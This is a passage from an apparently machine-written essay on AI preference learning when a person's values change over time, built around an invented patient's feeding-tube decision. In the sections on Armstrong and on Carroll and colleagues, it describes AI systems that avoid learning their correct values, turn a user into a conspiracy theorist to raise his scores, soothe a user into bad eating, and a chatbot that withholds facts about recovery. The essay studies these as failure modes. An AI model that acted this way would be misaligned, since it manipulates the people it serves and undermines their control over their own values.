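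A fairer test would use the patient's own earlier answers as the benchmark. Researchers could record what people want now, have surrogates and a predictor make their guesses, and ask the same people again after a few years or a serious illness. If a woman's old answers match her new ones 80 percent of the time and the predictor's guesses match her new ones 75 percent of the time, the predictor is doing nearly as well as an advance directive would. If the predictor's guesses matched her new answers more often than her old answers did, they would reflect something about how people like her change.

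Even that test could not check predictions beyond the last answer she was able to give. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that surrogates have to answer the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to. For a condition that people adapt to, such as locked-in syndrome, the question is ambiguous, because her wish might differ before and after she adapted. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers would give her wish before adapting, without indicating that it might change.

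### An unfamiliar case

None of the studies described here tests Yudkowsky's argument, because none gives people a new kind of case that they have to argue their way through. The kidney patients differ in the same eight ways in the last session as in the first. Raters see reworded versions of the same requests, and surrogates guess about comas and ventilators, which most adults have heard of. People in these studies can still waver or change how much weight they give each consideration.

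After several ordinary sessions, the researchers in the kidney design could introduce a borderline case, a patient who needs a kidney only because he gave one of his own to a stranger ten years ago. A model with eight weights could not represent that fact and would treat him like any other patient, while a language model that had also read the participant's reasons could at least guess how it would affect the verdict. The researchers would record both models' predictions before participants gave a verdict. Participants would then spend an hour discussing the case with people who disagreed, and answer again that day and a month later. A comparison group would answer at the same times without the discussion, to show how much people's answers change without it.

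If the language model predicted the verdicts that people still held a month after the discussion, their earlier choices and reasons would have contained more information about those verdicts than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. If it predicted only their first reactions, the discussion would probably have added something that the earlier choices and reasons lacked. The researchers could also vary the order of the arguments between groups to check whether those choices and reasons pointed to a single verdict.

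## Which stage of a person's values a learner should follow

Irene, an invented patient, signed an advance directive at 45 refusing a feeding tube if she ever became permanently unaware. At 68, after several months of talking with a hospital chatbot that helps people plan their care, she told her daughter she would now want the tube for as long as it worked, but she never changed the form. At 70 her heart stopped, and she has been in a persistent vegetative state since.

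A learner with a record of everything Irene said could follow her first answer, her latest one, or its estimate of what she would have concluded after more reflection. Its designers could also have had it keep asking her for as long as she could reply. Keswani and colleagues describe reweighting a person's choices when her values have legitimately changed, and using training that tolerates errors when she has only wavered. To choose between these methods, engineers still have to know which of these happened and what makes a change legitimate.

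### The earlier self and the present patient

Doctors and philosophers have argued about a version of this choice for decades, mostly in cases of dementia. Andrew Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves*, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), begins with two cases. Mr. Amato has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly contentedly in a care home, where he walks around half undressed and has little privacy. He doesn't mind, but he used to think privacy essential to a dignified life. Ms. Bell enjoys giving family heirlooms to her neighbors, though keeping them in the family once meant a great deal to her.

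The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin favored the person's earlier values. He distinguished experiential interests, such as being comfortable, from critical interests, such as achieving something or living up to an ideal. He thought that nothing serves a person's critical interests unless she endorses it at some level, and that living by her own convictions is itself good for her. While she still has a sense of her life as a whole, her current view has authority. Once she loses it, the people caring for her should follow her earlier view. On this view, Mr. Amato's children would have a reason to insist on privacy for his sake.

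Rebecca Dresser argues that a patient's interests depend on his current physical and mental capacities. She accepts that dignity and privacy matter to most competent people, but calls it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe impairments. Some philosophers add that advanced dementia can leave a different person in the same body, so the old values would have belonged to someone else. Franklin-Hall replies that this depends on a disputed theory of identity, and that someone can lose one value while keeping enough memory and personality to be plainly the same person.

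Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether something can be good for a person who can no longer care about it. People who think that slander harms a victim who never hears of it should have some sympathy for Dworkin's view that it can. But Mr. Amato can still feel annoyed if his children keep making him get dressed, and Dresser gives that annoyance more weight than Dworkin does.

Agnieszka Jaworska accepted Dworkin's structure but lowered the threshold. In 1999 she argued that to value something, a person needs only to be able to say what makes it good and to recognize that she could revise this judgment for better reasons. Many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's can do this without any view of their lives as a whole, so she concluded that we should follow their present values. She later lowered the threshold again, to the capacity to care about something.

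Franklin-Hall holds that a person's past and present perspectives can both have authority. For each value, he asks whether the person can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, and no longer holds the value, she has revised it. If she can't, the old value remains her last authentic judgment, though her present pleasures also count. When Ms. Bell's daughter reminds her about the heirlooms, Ms. Bell makes a joke and changes the subject. This could mean that she has revised the value or that she can no longer understand it.

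His distinction would be useful to a learner because it separates changing one's mind from losing the ability to do so. But it requires only the capacity to reflect, so it seems to count a healthy person's unnoticed drift as a revision, even if she never thought about the matter.

None of these views gives special authority to a person's first answer. The earlier self Dworkin defers to is the person just before she lost the capacity to judge, so in Irene's case his view supports following what she said at 68 rather than the form she signed at 45. Franklin-Hall sets aside end-of-life decisions because he thinks their high stakes distort the question about interests.

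### What the person would want after reflection

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped. Yudkowsky (2004) used this example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to introduce a person's "volition", what they would want under better conditions. He proposed that a superintelligent machine should start from what humankind would want under four conditions.

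The first two conditions are that people knew more and thought faster. The third is that they were more like the people they wish they were. For example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave it out of Fred's volition. The fourth condition is that people had "grown up farther together", since nobody develops values in isolation.

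Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes extrapolating the values of one person at a time. It identifies what is right with what she would want if she had more knowledge, more time to consider and assess arguments, more self-knowledge, and some added self-control. The extrapolation starts from the person as she is now, so if she later took a pill that made her approve of murder, that would not make murder right.

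Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to fail in some cases, and he suggested three measures of how badly. Spread is high when a person's reflection could lead to several different conclusions. Muddle is high when she contradicts herself, for instance by objecting to whichever option she gets. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her present self. If the result is too chaotic, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. It should also be easier for a distant or uncertain volition to block an action than to require one. He thought that people helping their friends should be even more cautious and do only what the friend would readily agree to.

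Critics doubt that extrapolation gives a single answer. Suppose one version of Irene reads McMahan first, becomes convinced that she is an embodied mind, and then finds George's arguments about human dignity unpersuasive. Another reads George first and distrusts McMahan. Both eventually know the same facts and have read the same books, but they disagree about the tube. If Hume was right about terminal values, more information cannot settle their disagreement.

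Somebody then has to decide which course of reflection counts, and that decision is itself a value judgment. A designer who wants Irene to imagine the patient's body vividly may get a different result from one who wants her to be calm and detached. Irene's own wishes about how to reflect could decide it, but she may be torn about those too, and it isn't obvious why they should outrank her wishes about the tube. The designer also can't just ask which method an idealized Irene would choose, because that presupposes a way of idealizing her. A method that brainwashed her could leave her convinced that it was the right one. And if it gave her far more knowledge and intelligence, she might change so much that her approval would be weak evidence of what she values now.

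A defender can hope that most reasonable courses of reflection reach the same conclusions, as they fairly often did in Freivogel's simulations. Partial agreement would also be useful. Even if the possible Irenes disagree about the tube, almost all of them might object to leaving her in pain or to spending her daughter's savings without asking. Yudkowsky's measure of spread allows for the disagreement that remains. But the machine needs a range of reflections to sample when it measures spread, and someone has to decide which reflections belong in that range.

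A more modest view treats idealized selves as advisers. Irene could have listened to what her better-informed selves would say and then made up her own mind, especially if she held a firm conviction she did not want to put at risk. This avoids most of the objections because nobody has to find the one correct idealization. But on this view extrapolation no longer determines what she values, and the advice doesn't help once she can no longer decide.

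### A learner that changes what it measures

A learner's questions can be manipulative even if nobody intended them to be, so asking people is not necessarily safer than extrapolating. Armstrong (2015) explained how this could happen in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, using an example based on a comedy sketch. An agent gives equal odds to two theories, that making cake is right and that causing deaths is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

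If the agent asks, it expects an equal chance of hearing "cake" and baking one cake or hearing "death" and causing three deaths. The mistake is to score these future acts by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. The cake then scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so asking has an expected score of 1, the average of the two. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it has a reason not to ask.

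Scoring each act by the values the agent will hold when it acts raises the score for asking to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which fixes this version of the problem. But if the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking scores only 1, while staying ignorant still scores 1.5, so it again avoids the question. If cakes were easier to make than deaths, it would have a reason to make sure someone told it "cake".

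Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics:

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

Here C(u) means that u is the correct set of values, and a is any action the agent could take, including asking. The rule requires that no action change, on average, the probability the agent assigns to u being correct. Suppose a learner puts the chance that Irene wants the tube at 0.5, and a neutral question gets her true view 80 percent of the time. A yes raises the estimate to 0.8 and a no lowers it to 0.2. The two answers are equally likely, so the average stays at 0.5. If a question is so slanted that she would say yes whatever she thought, her yes should leave the estimate at 0.5. A learner that follows the rule therefore gains nothing by slanting its questions, choosing a moment when she is tired, or asking the relative most likely to give a convenient answer.

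Armstrong found that even this rule is too weak. The agent could obey it and still avoid learning that the right option is whichever one is harder to carry out. He therefore required the rule to hold given any fact about the world, but did not know how to build an agent that satisfied this stricter version.

He also offered a simpler design that compensates an agent when its values change, by exactly enough that it gains nothing from preventing or hastening the change. But the agent then has no reason to protect the equipment used to correct its values, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

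These remedies concern the learner's values, but the person's values can change too. If a question prompts Irene to form a view for the first time, and she could equally go either way, a learner can obey Armstrong's rule and still influence what she comes to value.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this second kind of change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person scores what an AI system does, and the system can change how the person scores it over time. For example, Bob at first gives a score of −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system runs for three steps, showing him the theories at every step gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his scores at each moment will therefore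 convert him, although he didn't want this at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's selves should count. The table applies seven of them to Bob.

| Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | A weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The system converts him, given three steps | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Bob at the end | The system converts him, even in one step | It ignores everything he wanted before |
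| Bob at the start | The system leaves him alone | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | The system leaves him alone | It gives up improvements that the system could bring |
| Bob now, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone | It misses slow harms, such as lost trust from clickbait |
| One self that the designer calls correct | It depends on the designer | It requires a value judgment |
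| Every possible Bob, none of whom may lose | The system does nothing | It often forbids any action |

The eighth rule maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment but forbids altering how he would otherwise have changed. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows only inaction. They place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in the second-to-last row of their table.

Following the first answer can also change a person. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. A system that follows this wish encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates the life. The system keeps encouraging him because it still follows the wishes of his earlier self. A learner that followed only what Irene wrote at 45 might likewise steer her away from anything that could make her reconsider.

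These examples are tiny and assume that the system knows how people will change, so they prove that each rule can fail, but not that real systems often fail in these ways. Experiments with people suggest the concern is realistic. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared people who talked to a neutral chatbot with people whose chatbot tried to make their moral judgments stricter or more lenient. The researchers measured judgments at three points and concluded that the changes lasted. Participants found the persuasive chatbots about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, which the researchers took as a sign that the persuasion went largely unnoticed. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because someone can notice an argument without finding the speaker especially convincing.

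Someone can also influence a learner by changing how others describe their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that people often use political slogans when they state their values in free text, and that a slogan may express loyalty to a group or stand for a more complicated view. A woman who writes "death with dignity" on a planning form could mean that she would refuse a feeding tube, or only that she wants privacy and clean sheets. If the learner can't tell which she means, whoever popularized the phrase has some control over what the learner concludes.

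### Tests for a legitimate change

Carroll and colleagues point out that good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. If the system had taught Bob to read instead of showing him conspiracy theories, and he had hated the lessons until he learned to enjoy books, few people would object. A test for manipulation therefore has to account for how a change came about, as well as how satisfied people were before and after it.

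A natural test is whether the person would endorse the process that changed her values, but her answer may depend on when she considers it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is happy eating badly. Alice now endorses its influence, though she would have been horrified by it at the start. If endorsement afterwards is enough, even the most thorough manipulation passes the test. Requiring endorsement in advance would rule out some changes that people are later glad of, such as losing a prejudice they once wanted to keep.

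Requiring both is stricter, and it resembles the last row of the table. That row's rule is that every self the person could become must find the system's behavior at least as good as inaction. In symbols, EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every possible state of mind θ, where EUθ is expected utility as judged in that state and π is the system's behavior. Behavior that passes is hard to object to, but very little passes when a person's possible selves disagree strongly. The test also gives inaction a special status that may not be justified. At a hospital bedside, people could fairly dispute whether inaction means leaving the feeding tube in or keeping the computer out of the decision.

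Another test is whether the method would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. The preselected boxes on Halpern's directives probably fail it, since they could push patients either way. But many ordinary influences that people accept fail it too. People who love their home town would probably have loved another if they had grown up there, but they don't usually think they were manipulated into loving it. The test can also miss influence that relies on true but selective information.

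Designers could instead compare a change with what would have happened without the system, but that depends on what else would have influenced the person. Irene might have talked to her daughter, but she might also have watched a sensational television drama about a coma patient who woke up. Using only the values she held before the chatbot existed would exclude its influence, but those values would not include a considered answer to questions she faced only later.

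*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers a more practical test, a set of criteria for judging conversations with language models. Under these criteria, a model does not distort a person's values when it helps her put into words a value she already held, when it corrects a factual mistake and her values adjust as a result, or when she hears its view and then reaches her own conclusion. These distinctions match much of what people ordinarily mean by fair persuasion. But the criteria also exempt "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption", and in hard cases someone still has to decide which of the two occurred. The exemption for clarifying an existing value does not cover a person who forms a view only when asked, because she has no earlier value to clarify.

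*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) relies more on safeguards than on judging the change itself. The more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be that people endorse those preferences on reflection, know about the influence, and can challenge and reverse it. Independent measures of well-being would be another check. This seems sensible for a shopping assistant, but some of the safeguards fail in the feeding tube case, because people seldom challenge a view they are happy with and Irene can't reverse hers now.

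*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, explains why a test based only on better information can't always settle which stage of a person's values to follow. If she changed because she learned something, a system can estimate what she would prefer once informed. But people's values also drift, or change when they deliberately take up a new way of life, and neither necessarily leaves them better informed. Adding up the preferences of her past, present and future selves doesn't help much either, because someone must first decide how much each self counts.

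### Aiming at agreed norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should not treat anyone's preferences as its final target. It should follow the standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is uncertain what a person values. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice instead of pretending to know the best one. It lets her values grow without manipulating them, and it respects other people.

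They argue that developers already do something like this but describe it differently. When raters judge a language model's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they apply a standard to the answers rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Methods such as constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, make the standard more explicit.

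This approach has an advantage when values are unstable, because a planning chatbot can avoid leading questions, present both sides and have a nurse repeat the question later without knowing which of Irene's views reflects her true values. People who disagree about feeding tubes could still agree on those rules. Terri Schiavo's husband and parents might have agreed in advance that someone with no stake in the outcome should ask patients about their wishes.

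But people who agree on a procedure may still disagree when they have to apply it. "Follow the patient's wishes" is a widely shared norm, but it doesn't specify which wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow values to change through "normatively acceptable forms of exploration", which again requires telling acceptable influence from manipulation. Norms also change, as Catholic teaching on tube feeding did. And if developers train a model on people's judgments about good assistance, those judgments can vary with wording and order, as other judgments do.

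Defenders can reply that a norm is at least public, so people can argue about it before anyone is ill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want more than a majority vote on these standards. They suggest, for example, giving extra weight to the people a harm would affect most, or letting people veto uses they could reasonably reject. Disability groups would probably ask for such a veto over rules on withdrawing treatment, and people who dread being kept alive would ask for one over rules that continue it, so granting both would leave the hospital without a rule.

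Full agreement also takes time that a hospital may not have. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate what the affected people would agree to, using simpler methods chosen to fit the available time and computing power. A standing rule might be enough for an ordinary request, while a dispute over a feeding tube would justify discussion. These shortcuts make the ideal more usable, but they can approximate an agreement only if people would in fact reach one.

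### Irene's feeding tube

Nobody can ask Irene anything now, so the learner has to rely on her written refusal, her later spoken wish and a general idea of her character. The table shows what each approach seems to recommend.

| What the learner follows | Recommendation | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer | Withdraw the tube | Nothing she said later |
| Her latest answer | Keep the tube | A still later answer |
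| Dworkin: her convictions while she could judge | Keep the tube, if she meant what she told her daughter | Evidence that her remark was not a real conviction |
| Dresser: her present interests | None, if she feels nothing | Signs of comfort or pain |
| Extrapolated volition | Keep the tube for now, if the possible Irenes disagree | Strong agreement among them |
| No self may lose compared with inaction | Whatever the doctors would have done anyway | A different account of inaction |
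| Agreed norms | Depends on the rule for spoken and written wishes | A new agreement |
| A procedure that keeps asking | Turn to her daughter, since it is too late to ask Irene | Answers collected before she fell ill |

The recommendation to keep the tube for now follows Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open when the result is uncertain. Merrell's objection to erring on the side of life applies here too.

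Whether to follow Irene's directive or her later wish depends largely on what happened in her conversations with the chatbot. Suppose she signed the directive because she believed that permanently unaware patients feel constant hunger, and the chatbot explained that they don't. Her wish would then have changed because a false belief was corrected. Under the criteria in *Who's in Charge?*, that change would not be distortion, and extrapolating her values with the same fact would probably favor the tube too, so the directive would have little claim to represent her.

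Now suppose the hospital had trained the chatbot to maximize how satisfied people felt after each conversation. It told Irene hopeful stories about recovery because people who heard them gave it higher ratings, and it never mentioned how rare such recoveries are. She still told her daughter the same thing. The younger Irene would probably have objected to this process, and the directive is the better guide, unless she would have changed her mind after hearing the full facts.

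If Irene turned out to have some awareness, the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser would have practical consequences. Dresser would look first at whether she seemed comfortable or in pain, while Dworkin would still rely on her earlier convictions. Franklin-Hall would ask whether she could still understand those convictions, and doctors might be unable to find out.

Asking Irene repeatedly would have been most useful in the two years before her heart stopped. A nurse could have repeated the question after a few weeks, without the chatbot and with balanced information about recovery. If Irene had gone back to her old answer, the hospital would have had a reason to distrust the conversations. If she had kept the new answer and could explain it, the hospital could have helped her change the form.
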